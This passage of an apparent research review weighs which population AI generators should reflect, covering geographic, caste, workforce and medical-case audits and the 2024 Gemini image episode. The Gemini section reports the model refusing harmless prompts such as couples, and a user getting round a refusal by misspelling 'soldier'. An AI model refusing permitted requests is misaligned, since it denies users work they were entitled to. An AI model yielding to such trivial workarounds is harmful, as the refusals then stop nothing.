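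When the prompt named no country, the United States scored highest, at 3.35, followed by India at 3.23. The other 25 countries all scored below 3, and Greece, Japan and Finland scored lowest, at about 2. Scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but were almost unrelated to its income per person (−0.03).

The low scores are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. A generator that followed the world's population exactly would set only about one image in 800 in Greece, so Greek participants would still find most of its images foreign. The similar scores for the United States and India are stronger evidence of bias. India has about four times as many people, so a generator that followed population should resemble India much more often than the United States.

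The study's participants were also a poor sample of the world. Basu and colleagues contacted people in 88 countries through crowdworking sites but got enough responses from only 27. Of these, 15 were European and one was African. China, Indonesia and Nigeria were missing. The results can't show how well the images matched the surroundings of most of the world's people.

The 2026 audit by Wei and colleagues provides newer evidence about images of people rather than houses and roads. Across its eight generators, an average of 49% of the faces for "a person" were White, compared with about 11% of the world's population. Black people made up 8% of the faces and about 17% of the population. The "Others" category fell furthest short of its population share, with about 17% of the faces.

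Asian faces made up an average of 26% across the eight models, close to the 29% of the world's people who live in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. But Hunyuan, a Chinese model whose faces were about 90% Asian, raised that average considerably. The average for the other seven was about 17%. Even in the model closest to the world's mix, 23% of the faces would have had to change group to match that mix.

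Language models also favour certain places. When asked to name a country, most of them fall back on a few common answers such as Canada, according to research summarised by Liu, Janowicz and Karimi (2026), in *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation*. Newer models were not necessarily more varied. This line of research measures variety with the Hill number, a formula from ecology that converts a set of shares into an equivalent number of equally common places. One version is

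D = 1 / Σ *p*ₖ²

where *p*ₖ is the share of outputs that feature place *k*. Six equally common regions give a D of 6, but the world's actual population, spread over the six regions in the table above, gives only 2.5 because so many people live in Asia. A system with a score above 2.5 would be more varied than the world's population and would therefore fail to match it. A high score on this measure suits someone who wants equal shares for places, not equal weight for people.

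A system could try to vary the place simply by adding a country to the user's prompt. In Basu and colleagues' study, naming the participant's country raised the average score from 2.39 to 3.49, and every country's score improved. But 14 of the 27 countries still scored only between 3 and 3.5.

Liu and colleagues asked OpenAI's image generators, including newer models such as GPT Image 1.5, for a picture of Vienna 30 times each. The models kept showing the same landmark or similar ones. Some older models produced more varied pictures than newer ones, but of lower quality. One picture showed St Stephen's Cathedral in front of the State Opera, a view that doesn't exist in Vienna. The expanded prompts varied more than the pictures made from them. A developer who added place names to prompts could therefore get the right mix of countries but show the same few sights, and perhaps the same few kinds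 of people, for each country.

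## The user's locality or audience

A worldwide target treats a request typed in Nairobi exactly like one typed in Manchester. Many people would expect different pictures in the two cities, on the grounds that "a doctor" normally means a doctor from around here. But "local" can refer to at least four populations:

- the residents of a place that the request names, such as Lima in "a nurse in Lima"
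- the people who live around the user
- the people who speak the language of the request
- the audience the user is writing for

Suppose a teacher in Nairobi asks a chatbot, in English, for a story about a nurse who visits a school, and plans to send it to a partner class in Manchester. Her request names no place, so the story could reflect the people around her, English speakers in general, or her audience. The people around her are mostly Black Kenyans. English speakers live on every continent, and their ethnic mix depends heavily on whether we count second-language speakers. Her audience is a class of British children, some of whom may have family in Pakistan, Poland or Nigeria. If she added "in Lima", the residents of Lima would become the obvious population to reflect, and the other three would matter much less.

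When a teacher asks for a story without naming a place, the right characters depend on her purpose. If she wants to show her pupils what life is like in Kenya, the characters should be Kenyan. If she wants the pupils to recognise themselves, the characters should resemble them. Zheng and colleagues' benchmark uses the residents of the named place, but they also accept that writing for a particular audience or language community could make another population relevant.

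Language is the least convincing of the four because it is mainly a clue to where the user might be. The language of a prompt does affect what image generators show, but the people shown don't mirror the people who speak it. Kolors, for example, showed almost no women when prompted in Chinese, although about half of Chinese speakers are women.

### What people leave unsaid

One argument for showing local people starts from how people communicate:

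1. Speakers leave out what they expect listeners to fill in from their shared surroundings.
2. A user who mentions no place probably expects the system to fill in the user's own.
3. The system should therefore show people from the user's surroundings.

Someone in Nairobi who says it's raining means it's raining in Nairobi. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described people's underlying habit of expecting one another to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more.

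An invented doctor has no true nationality, but a user may well have had a place in mind, so a developer can test this argument by asking users what they expected. *I don't see myself represented here at all* (Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan, late 2023) came close to such a test. The researchers showed 133 crowdworkers 50 images of "a person" generated by Stable Diffusion and asked them to rank 20 by how well they matched expectations. The image most often ranked at or near the top was only 40th of the 50 in average similarity to the others, so the model's typical person was not the one people expected. But the researchers pooled the rankings across nationalities, so the result doesn't show whether participants expected someone from their own country.

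The second premise is the doubtful one. A local illustrator and her customer both know where they are, but a chatbot may have no information about the user's location, and the user may know this. Users also adapt their requests. Someone in Nairobi who has learned that asking for "a doctor" produces a White American will start typing "a Kenyan doctor", and may then mean something different when they leave out "Kenyan". Even if the argument succeeds, it only identifies a place, and doesn't settle whether the output should reflect Kenya's residents or Kenya's doctors.

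Another argument for local images is that they are more useful. A clinic in Nairobi that needs a vaccination leaflet, for example, has little use for pictures of families dressed for snow. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a video aimed at a particular group will do badly if viewers can't relate to the people in it, though they didn't test this. Basu and colleagues found that naming participants' country made images look more like their surroundings. That is a reason to expect local images to be more useful, but the finding isn't a measure of usefulness.

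If the aim is usefulness, outputs should reflect the audience rather than the user's location, because the audience has to relate to the result. The unwelcome implication is that an AI should show light-skinned models if an advertiser's customers respond better to them. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to limit usefulness by appealing to another value.

Both arguments rest on relevance. Supporters of local targets often add that respect for a community means letting its view of itself shape how it appears. An Egyptian woman told Ghosh and colleagues that Stable Diffusion seemed to portray her country "only in Pharaoh terms". Showing this respect requires knowing who speaks for the community, which is difficult when its most powerful members describe it in ways that others reject.

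### Local minorities

Matching outputs to the user's locality could replace a global majority with a local one and leave local minorities no better off. Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users of 12 nationalities about images of their own nationality or gender, and several described this problem.

A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with in the images of people from Canada, which he associated with "tall white guys with beards". An Argentinian man found that the Black and brown people of his country were missing. A man from an Indian city accepted that most of the 50 images would show rural people, since most Indians are rural, but he had expected one or two to show people like him. A Bangladeshi woman thought the images of women from Bangladesh were fairly accurate, but she found no sign of the small Indigenous community she belongs to.

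Matching the local population would have largely answered both complaints. Visible minorities are 26.5% of Canada's population, so a matching set of 50 people would include about 13 of them. Roughly a third of Indians live in cities, so the Indian man could have expected about 17 urban people, far more than he asked for. In both cases, the model had apparently repeated a stereotype of the majority instead of reflecting the local population.

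The Bangladeshi woman's case is harder because a generator that matches residents exactly will still leave a group that makes up 1% of the population out of about 60% of sets of 50 images. Only a minimum share, or a system that deliberately varies its images, would reliably include such a group. The objection is therefore stronger against strict proportionality for very small groups than against using local populations in general.

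The interviews are better evidence of how people can feel about these images than of how many feel that way. Ghosh and colleagues spoke to only one or two English speakers per country and say nobody should treat these participants as representatives of their cultures.

### Caste in India

Caste is a hereditary hierarchy that has shaped work, marriage and worship in South Asia for centuries. Dalits, whom higher castes treated as "untouchable", are at the bottom. The Indian government recognises Scheduled Castes (mostly Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes as disadvantaged groups. Everyone else belongs to the General castes.

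For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half of the prompts asked for the participants' caste where relevant. With the plainest of these prompts, the General castes' share of birth stories exceeded their share of the state's population by amounts ranging from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. For deaths, the excess ranged from 23 to 57 points.

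A local majority does not explain this result, because the government places about 64% of Indians in the three disadvantaged groups. The General castes are a high-status numerical minority, and outputs that matched the resident population would show them much less often. Hindus, by contrast, are a majority, but GPT-4 still overrepresented them in all four states, even though Muslims make up about 14% of Indians.

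Seth and colleagues then showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one, which helped inconsistently. For births in Rajasthan, asking for another story pushed the General castes below their population share, but in Uttar Pradesh they remained as much as 43 points above it. Some of the added variety was shallow or false. Stories about tribal people often used the word "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2% of the stories set in Odisha contained caste names that the researchers could not trace.

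The weddings show a limit of matching population shares. Marriages between castes were far more common in the stories than in reality, perhaps because the model picked the bride's and groom's castes separately. If group *i* has a share *p*ᵢ of the population and partners pair up at random, the share of marriages between groups is

Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

If three castes make up 40%, 40% and 20% of a community and people marry without regard to caste, 64% of marriages will be between castes. The rates in the stories were broadly consistent with such random pairing. A system could therefore match every caste's share exactly and still depict a society where caste hardly affects marriage. Some people would welcome that as an ideal, but it doesn't portray the community accurately.

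Newer models also link caste to status. *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2026) describes an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude. When asked to name the most intelligent engineer in an office, all three chose surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma. For a person doing "manual scavenging", the outlawed but persistent practice of clearing human waste by hand, Grok chose Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is tied to communities forced into this work.

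The same audit asked the models to polish professional introductions. Gemini deleted the word "Dalit" from a researcher's description of himself but kept his surname. Many Dalits use the word as a chosen political identity, so deleting it overrides how they see themselves, which local targets are supposed to respect. Claude deleted the word in some cases and kept it in others, and Grok was more likely to keep it. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate gives examples instead of rates, so the audit doesn't show how often these things happen.

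Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*, found similar links in pictures. In December 2025 they had Gemini's image model create 1,536 scenes of people given one of 16 Indian names eating, studying, working, praying, living in a neighbourhood or living abroad. One person with an upper-caste name stood smiling in a clean street, while another with a lower-caste name held a broom in a dirty one. The model also showed some people without a surname doing work associated with caste, such as pottery. Hindu deities appeared in homes, schools and workplaces although the prompts did not mention them.

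Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers should study caste as a relation between people, visible in who leads a prayer or who eats beside whom, as well as a set of categories to count. Their evidence comes from close readings of selected images. They had only one image per name or pair of names for each prompt, so any single contrast could be chance. In the school stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, one group also had most of the weaker roles, which supports the general point.

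### Country, state or neighbourhood

A developer who chooses to reflect the user's locality must also decide how large an area that covers. Scheduled Tribes make up about 9% of India's population, but 22% in Odisha and 1% in Tamil Nadu. Out of 100 stories about a family, a national target would give users in both states 9 about tribal families, while a state target would give 22 to a user in Odisha and 1 to a user in Tamil Nadu.

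The request sometimes suggests a geographic scale. "A member of parliament" suggests a country, "a bus driver" a city, and "the people next door" a street. For "a doctor" or "a family", several scales are reasonable, and the country is often the most practical because it has the best statistics.

Where ethnic or religious groups live apart, a target based on the user's neighbourhood would also reproduce that separation. People in uniform areas would see almost nobody from other groups, whereas a national target would at least include the rest of the country.

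### Guessing who the user is

A system needs only a user's rough location to show the people around them. The country is usually enough, and it reveals little about the user. To show people *like* the user, the system has to infer the user's own ethnicity, religion or caste, perhaps from a name or past conversations. Some people have good reasons to keep these facts private, and a picture can expose the inference to anyone looking at the screen.

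Such guesses will also often be wrong. If users in Canada resembled the country's population, a system that assumed they all belonged to the majority would be wrong about roughly one in four.

Many people object to being judged by group statistics, even correct ones. Singha, an Indian academic from a Dalit family, used ChatGPT for an academic cover letter, and the experience brought back old pain. In an *MIT Technology Review* investigation excerpted by The Living Library, he objects that ChatGPT signals who is fit to write such a letter "by considering what is most likely or most probable".

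This objection is strong against showing people like the user, but much weaker against showing people from the user's country. A system can draw characters from Canada's population without implying anything about the Canadian who asked. The objection gets stronger as the area gets smaller, because in a segregated city a neighbourhood can reveal a person's probable ethnicity. That is another reason to use the country rather than a smaller area. Asking the user would avoid the guess but add a step.

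How far current products adapt to individual users is unclear. Language can change who appears, and Singh and colleagues' images suggest that a name in the prompt can change a person's apparent status. But their audit and those by Seth and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues supplied no stored user profile, so they cannot show whether a chatbot's memory of a user changes the people it depicts. A product that used its users' names might treat those users the way Gemini treated the named people in Singh and colleagues' images.

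### The precedent of children's books

British surveys of children's books have compared characters with their audience for years. The Centre for Literacy in Primary Education (CLPE), a charity, launched an annual survey in 2018. Court notes in *Reflecting Realities* that it was inspired by an American survey with data going back to 1985. Arts Council England's *Time for change* reports that the first CLPE survey found a minority ethnic main character in only 1% of children's books published in 2017, while 32% of school-age children in the UK were from minority ethnic backgrounds.

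Another organisation, Inclusive Books for Children, examined 2,189 books published in 2025 for children under 10. Reece (2026), in *Inclusive Books for Children releases third Excluded Voices report*, gives these figures:

| Heritage | Books with a main character of this heritage | Share of books | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 47 | 2.1% | 8.5% |
| South Asian | 30 | 1.4% | 12.4% |
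| Middle Eastern and North African | 3 | 0.1% | 2.2% |

Comparing characters in children's books with the children themselves is flawed because many of the characters are animals, a problem that Full Fact's *A survey of diversity in children's books is flawed* (2021) identified in CLPE's work. CLPE had reported that 5% of books from 2019 had a minority ethnic main character, while 33.5% of primary pupils were from minority ethnic backgrounds, but only 64% of participating publishers' books had human main characters. Counting only those books raises the 5% to about 8%, which is still far below the pupils' share. Full Fact also objected that CLPE counted the books publishers sent in and divided by a total from a separate database, so any missing submissions would make the result too low.

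Animal characters are unlikely to explain the gaps in the newer figures either. For the gap to disappear, about three quarters of the 2,189 books would need to have no human main character in the case of Black characters, and almost nine tenths in the case of South Asian characters.

CLPE uses pupils as the comparator because it holds that children need to see role models who look like them. If that is right, it supports a similar target for an AI product that writes stories for British children. The audience is known, the children are still forming ideas about who can be a hero or a doctor, and national statistics describe them as a group, so nobody has to guess a particular child's ethnicity. The argument is much weaker for an adult who asks a general assistant for a picture of a doctor.

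The surveys compare the people shown with the audience only for certain attributes. For example, children's books include grandparents even though no pupils are grandparents, and nobody objects to this. For disability, the kind of condition may be the relevant detail. *Inaugural Reflecting Disability Study Published* (Reece, 2026) reports that 10% of children's books from 2024 featured disabled people, but the books rarely showed the conditions children most often have, such as learning and mental health conditions.

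Matching the audience also does not ensure that people are portrayed well. University of Glasgow's *'Diversity' in decline* (2024) criticises publishers for answering the demand for representative books with tokenistic characters. Inclusive Books for Children found that only 73 of the 150 titles with a minority ethnic, disabled or neurodivergent main character were by authors and illustrators who shared that background. Changing the mix of characters in AI-written stories could not address this concern about who creates the books.

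The precedent is weakest for personalised stories. A publisher sells the same book to everyone, whereas a chatbot can write a new one for each child. If it gave every child a hero of the child's own ethnicity, the ethnic mix of its heroes would exactly match that of the nation's children, yet no child would read about a hero from another group. The children's author Serena Patel, commenting on the 2026 survey, said that children need stories that reflect "both the lives they live and the ones they don't". To provide that, a developer would need a target for the range of characters each child reads about over many stories, as well as one for the country.

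## The people who currently hold the role

The workforce proposal is that outputs should reflect the people who hold the role now. In the United States, about 33% of the chief executives and 15% of the engineers shown would then be women. A target based on residents, whether of the world or of one country, gives the same mix of people for every job, which many users would find strange. Most nurses are women and most electricians are men, and someone who asks for a picture of either may expect to see the kind of people who do the work.

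Supporters of this proposal want AI outputs to be faithful to the world as it is, even if they disapprove of the current workforce. They can believe that company boards pass over talented women and still think a system should be truthful in the details it fills in for a user.

### What people learn from pictures

The main argument for the proposal concerns viewers' beliefs:

1. People learn what a job is like partly from the pictures and stories they see.
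2. If the people in those outputs differ from the real workforce, some viewers will come to believe false things about it.
3. A developer should avoid causing false beliefs when it can.
4. The outputs should therefore follow the workforce.

*Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2023) supports the first premise by citing psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, made people's social categories more rigid. Only experiments with viewers can show how large the effect is for generated pictures.

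Profiles that make the workforce look more equal than it is can mislead as much as prejudiced ones. The worker profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected included salaries. In the occupations they could compare, official US figures showed men earning a median of $7,592 a year more than women. The median gap was zero in the profiles from three of the four models and $750 in Gemini's. Someone who learned about American work from these profiles would conclude that the pay gap had closed. Gemini's mostly female software developers would also suggest that women had no trouble entering that field.

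The argument gives a stronger reason to avoid large departures from the facts than to match them exactly. Viewers can learn the wrong lesson from accurate proportions too. Small sets of pictures often leave out a minority, so a child may see four engineers who are all men and conclude that women can't be engineers. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that accuracy can make inequities look natural. The second premise also assumes that viewers take the outputs as information about the workforce, which is plausible for a careers leaflet but much less plausible for a detective story.

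### The case against incumbents as a standard

Zheng and colleagues accept that workforce statistics can be accurate, but deny that accuracy makes them a standard for invented characters. Their argument has five steps:

1. Incumbents are people who already have the job, so their make-up is the outcome of a process.
2. That process includes schooling and training, barriers to entry and promotion, employers' personnel practices, and discrimination.
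3. The final figures combine all these influences and can't show which of them, if any, should affect who appears in a story.
4. Accurate measurement therefore establishes only what the outcome is. A story can portray a chief executive's work faithfully without reproducing the demographic shares of real chief executives.
5. Anyone who wants outputs to follow the incumbents needs a further aim, fidelity to the workforce, and has to defend that aim for the use in question.

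For the third step, Zheng and colleagues borrow a model by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who studied fairness in automated decisions. Differences between groups can arise when people develop their potential into abilities, when those abilities are measured, and when someone makes the final decision. Suppose women are 33% of chief executives in each of two countries, but for different reasons. In one, boards reject qualified women. In the other, boards choose fairly, but few women apply because the job is hard to combine with raising children.

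Even a perfectly fair labour market would produce statistics about who got the job, and someone would still have to explain why invented characters should reproduce them. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the labour market being unjust, and it doesn't include the claim that following the workforce endorses discrimination.

A defender of the workforce proposal can reply that history also shaped who lives in a country. Wars moved borders, immigration laws kept some people out, and governments decided whom to count. If a history of exclusion disqualifies the people who now hold the role, it should also disqualify the residents whom Zheng and colleagues prefer.

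People who favor showing residents concede that the resident population also has a history. But they say that residents are the public a story portrays, and that nobody has to get the job to be counted among them, whereas incumbents are the people who got it. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because those who favor residents never rejected incumbents merely for having a history. But the answer depends on their premise that a story about a doctor in Brazil portrays Brazilian society, and someone who thinks it portrays Brazilian doctors will reject that. The argument therefore shows that incumbents aren't automatically the default, but not that residents are the better choice.

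Residents are the wrong population for some attributes. If images of surgeons matched the ages of residents, some would show young children. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem because their targets cover sex, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation but not age. Sex can cause the same problem. The Catholic Church ordains only men, so showing half of Catholic priests as women would misrepresent the role.

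One solution is to count only people eligible for the role, a population that Zheng and colleagues mention as one that would need its own justification. If "eligible" means holding a medical degree, the target again reflects who got into medical school. A narrower rule would exclude only people whom the role itself excludes, such as children from surgery, and otherwise match the resident population. This avoids the absurd results without reproducing all the effects of past hiring.

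### Uses that call for fidelity

Zheng and colleagues accept that outputs should sometimes match reality, and give simulating a workforce and reconstructing the past as examples. A company that uses generated profiles to plan software for engineers needs those profiles to resemble its likely customers, and would plan badly if it relied on Gemini's mostly female engineers. A newspaper illustrating an article on male-dominated boardrooms has to show one.

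Synthetic health records are another case, because researchers use them in place of real patients' records. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* compared records from seven models with real patients across 20 diseases. The vast majority of models overstated Black patients' share by more than ten percentage points for HIV, hypertension and pre-eclampsia (a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy). A researcher who used such records to plan a clinic or test a diagnostic tool could draw false conclusions about real people.

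In all these uses, an output that doesn't match the people who actually hold the role causes a problem the user would recognise, which isn't true of a doctor on a birthday card.

### What audits assume about the true distribution

Researchers compared pictures with labour statistics before image generators existed. In 2015, Kay, Matuszek and Munson studied Google Image Search and described three ways its results could relate to the workforce. In a "reality" model, women's share of the pictures equals their share of the occupation. In a "balanced" model, it is 50%, and in a "stereotype" model, it is further from 50% than their real share. They found that the results slightly exaggerated stereotypes and slightly underrepresented women, so an occupation with 50% women would have about 45% in the results. Later researchers applied the same comparison to systems that generate new pictures of people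 instead of retrieving existing ones.

Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, were among the first to compare the people in generated images with labour statistics. They took 50 images per occupation from DALL·E 2 and an early version of Stable Diffusion, had three crowdworkers label each one, and compared the results with US figures for 2022. The share of women was within five percentage points of the real share in only eight of 43 occupations for DALL·E 2 and seven for Stable Diffusion.

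With only 50 images per occupation, a generator that perfectly matched the workforce would still miss that five-point margin by chance in many occupations, but it should fall within it in at least about half. The shortage of Black workers is harder to attribute to chance. DALL·E 2 showed none in 72% of occupations. If 10% of an occupation's workers were Black, a matched generator would produce a set of 50 images with no Black workers about once in 200 attempts.

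Women's share of the images correlated strongly with their real share of each occupation, at 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. Both generators ranked the occupations roughly correctly by share of women but got the proportions wrong, an error that a correlation alone would not show.

Naik and Nushi acknowledge that their statistics describe only the United States, although their prompts named no country. They also acknowledge that if a model's outputs matched those statistics, this would show only that the model doesn't make the existing bias worse, not that it is fair, since the real distribution is itself biased.

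Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, give the true distribution a larger part, because they use it to define a stereotype. For a group such as doctors or Iranians, and an attribute that people associate with the group, the score is

stereotype score = max(0, share in the images − true share)

The researchers generated 2,000 images per nationality with each of three models. In Stable Diffusion 3's images, 69% of Iranians wore turbans. The researchers put the true share at 0.2%, so the model's score, the difference between the two, is 68.8 points. A rule of equal shares would have required turbans on half of the Iranians shown, which is why some attributes need to be compared with real-world figures.

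The score counts errors only in the direction of the stereotype. If 77% of the US chief executives a model depicts are women, then 23% are men, compared with 67% in reality, so the score for the stereotype "male" is zero. Dehdashtian and colleagues would call that set biased but not stereotyped. The distinction is useful as long as readers don't take a zero to mean that the outputs match the workforce.

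A more serious problem is that the true share is sometimes a guess. When the researchers found no precise statistics, for instance on traditional clothing, they treated the attribute as a matter of choice and assumed a share of 50%. They used this figure for the share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero. Stable Diffusion 3 showed sombreros on 17.6% of Mexicans and scored zero. If the real share were 1%, its score would be 16.6 points, and FLUX.1's would rise from 8.6 to 57.6. The sombrero result therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption, unlike the turban result, which is based on an estimate of actual behaviour.

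The workforce data used to audit AI-generated images of doctors can be out of date or poorly suited to the audit's purpose. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* compared its images of critical care doctors with US data collected two years before the images were generated, a lag that is hard to avoid because such statistics take a year or two to appear. In *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*, Lee, Morcos and colleagues (2024) also compared images with the current US profession, though they were concerned that biased images could undermine efforts to diversify it. Images that matched the profession exactly would not exaggerate its imbalance, but they would do little to help those efforts.

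### Patients in medical teaching

The case for fidelity is strongest in medicine, where a patient's sex or ancestry can be part of what a student needs to learn. Prostate cancer occurs only in men. Eclampsia, which causes seizures, occurs only during or soon after pregnancy, so a picture of a man with eclampsia is wrong whatever population the developer wanted to reflect.

*Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports errors of this kind. In 2024, the team used Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney to generate 9,060 photorealistic faces of patients with 29 diseases. Twelve researchers rated the patients' apparent age, sex, ethnicity and weight. Adobe's and Meta's generators showed some women with prostate cancer and some men with eclampsia. The team suspects that developers' attempts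 to balance the sexes contributed to these errors, though it couldn't inspect the systems.

Only Meta's images of multiple sclerosis and of liver cirrhosis matched real patients in age, sex and ethnicity. The ethnicity test was not very strict. The researchers added up the gaps for each group and accepted any total below 50 percentage points, which allows almost a quarter of the patients shown to be in the wrong group. The total was 86 points for Adobe's images of pyloric stenosis, a stomach blockage in infants. White patients made up 79% of those images but 36% of real cases.

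Language models that write teaching cases tend to make a different mistake, which is to show a disease's typical patients too often. Zack, Lehman and colleagues tested GPT-4's patient descriptions in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (2024). Managed Healthcare Executive (2024), a trade publication, reported that the patient was Black in 97% of the model's cases of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs.

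*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that write out their reasoning before answering. The study collected 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions, specified US patients, and counted any gap of more than 20 percentage points from published US rates as a significant error. At least one ethnic group exceeded that threshold in 14 conditions for o3-mini and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 12 for GPT-4. In the median condition, o3-mini overstated Black patients' share by 44 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 31, compared with 15 for GPT-4. Both newer models also overstated the majority sex's share.

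DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may have made things worse. In a sample of 20 cases, Docking and colleagues saw the model choose a patient's ethnicity because the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without consulting any rates. A disease can be more prevalent in a group that makes up a minority of its patients, so this rule can fail to pick even the most common ethnicity among patients, which is a larger error than always picking it.

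Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) focused on patients' sex in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4o each write 1,000 cases for each of 15 heart and blood-vessel conditions.

| Condition | Model | Men among generated patients | Men among US patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | 93% | about 61% |
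| Heart failure | GPT-4 | 90% | about 50% |
| High blood pressure | GPT-4 | 88% | about 49% |

GPT-4 showed too many men in 14 of the 15 conditions. The newer GPT-4o did so in 11 and showed too many women in the other four. Developers have since replaced both models, but Docking and colleagues' comparison gives no reason to assume that better reasoning fixes the problem.

### Which country's patients

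Disease rates depend on the population measured, and the studies used different populations. Docking and colleagues and Krieger and colleagues used US figures. Wiegand and colleagues used worldwide figures where they could, and found that White people made up 20% of patients across the diseases they studied. The generators' shares of White patients, which ranged from 28% to 87%, were all too high by that standard, but even 28% might be too low for a hospital in a mostly White country.

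The mix of patients depends on both the risk of disease and the make-up of the population. If members of a group are *r* times as likely as other people to have a disease, and the group is a share *p* of the population, its share of patients is

*rp* / (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

If a group has three times everyone else's risk of a disease, it will account for 31% of patients in a country where it is 13% of the population, but 6% in a country where it is 2%. A teaching case built on one country's rates can therefore give students elsewhere the wrong expectations, even if the biology is the same in both places. For most teaching, it makes sense to reflect the patients in the country where the students will practise.

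### Patients who are not typical

Always showing the typical patient can harm other patients. Suppose students each read ten heart attack cases. If 61% of the patients are men, fewer than 1% of the students will see no women. If 93% are men, as in GPT-4o's cases, 48% of the students will see none. Krieger and colleagues warn that such materials may contribute to doctors recognising women's heart disease too late, but neither they nor Docking and colleagues measured the effect on diagnosis.

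In their second experiment, Krieger and colleagues found that a patient's sex can change GPT-4o's diagnosis. They made a male and a female version of each of 50 real patients' notes and asked the model 100 times per version for the ten most likely diagnoses. Accuracy differed between the versions for 11 notes, and was lower for the woman in eight of these and for the man in three. The correct diagnosis of abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery, ranked 6.2 on average for the man and 9.1 for the woman. In four of the 11, the model ranked anxiety or panic higher for the woman, a mistake that doctors also make with women's heart symptoms. Most of the differences were small, and their effect on real care is unknown.

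Some of this may come from using disease rates correctly. Aneurysms of this kind are more common in men, so a model that reasons from the rates will rank an aneurysm as less likely for a woman than for a man with the same symptoms. That may make its guesses more accurate across many patients but less accurate for the women who have the disease. Better proportions in teaching cases wouldn't remove this conflict, because it comes from the rates themselves.

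The recorded rates may also be wrong in the same direction. Krieger and colleagues took their rates from large national datasets, including hospital records. If doctors mistake some women's heart attacks for anxiety, those women may be missing from the count, which would put the true share of men below 61%. Zheng and colleagues' objection to workforce statistics therefore partly applies here too, because diagnosis records partly reflect how doctors have treated different patients. Medicine differs because it has a clear aim, teaching students to recognise disease, which justifies using the rates despite their flaws.

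That aim doesn't always require matching the real proportions. When few patients with a disease are women, a teacher who wants students to recognise it in women should oversample female cases, as survey researchers do with small groups. The teacher should also state the real rate so that students can correct the impression the cases give.

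## The population of the period depicted

A request can name a time as well as a place. Under one proposal, outputs for such requests should reflect the population of the period. Someone who asks for "a German soldier from 1943" wants a soldier typical of that army in that year, rather than of today's soldiers or humanity as a whole, because the date picks out a group of real people. Most people find this obvious, and the best-known failure of an image generator came from not doing it.

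### The Gemini episode

Google added image generation to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024. Later that month, a user asked for a German soldier in 1943 and Gemini refused. When he tried again with a misspelling, "a 1943 German Solidier", Gemini produced images of several people of colour in German uniforms, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Bangkok Post. In *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson described a similar set of images that appeared to show a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for "a US senator from the 1800s" returned images of what looked like Black and Native American women, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922.

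Quartz reported that another user posted pictures of a female pope and a Black pope. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers, nearly all the men in the pictures were white, but other users said they had got mostly non-white men. People also complained about the results of requests set in the present. Gemini drew Chinese and Black couples but refused to draw white couples, and a former Google employee posted pictures of "an American woman" and "a Swedish woman" that seemed to show mostly or only women of colour.

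Google paused the generation of people on 22 February. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained what had gone wrong. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as the senators. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts, including those for couples.

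Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before launches (Albergotti, 2024, *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*). In August 2024, Google began restoring pictures of people with a newer model, Imagen 3, starting with paying users (Google, *New in Gemini*). Baum and Villasenor note that critics also faulted Meta's generator for depicting racially diverse Founding Fathers.

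### One rule for every request

*Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) quotes Gemini's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, as saying that Google designed its image generation to "reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts such as a person walking a dog. Gemini seems to have applied much the same variety to a request for German soldiers in 1943. It should have used the ethnic mix of those soldiers, which was very different from that of Gemini's users. A few thousand Indian volunteers served in one of the German army's legions, among many millions of soldiers, so an accurate generator might show one of them once in a few thousand pictures.

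"An American woman" is different because a country narrows the group much less than a date and a role do. If 59% of American women are White, four women drawn at random will include no White woman about 3% of the time. One such set is weak evidence, but many such sets in a row would show that the outputs don't follow the country's population.

In *Beyond Overcorrection*, Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025) built DivBench, a test of 60 prompts. They treated an attribute as fixed if it followed from the meaning of a word ("actress"), a rule (only a baptised man can become pope) or a well-documented record (no woman has been US president). Otherwise they expected variety, as for "farmer". Under this approach, some requests about the past leave more open than others.

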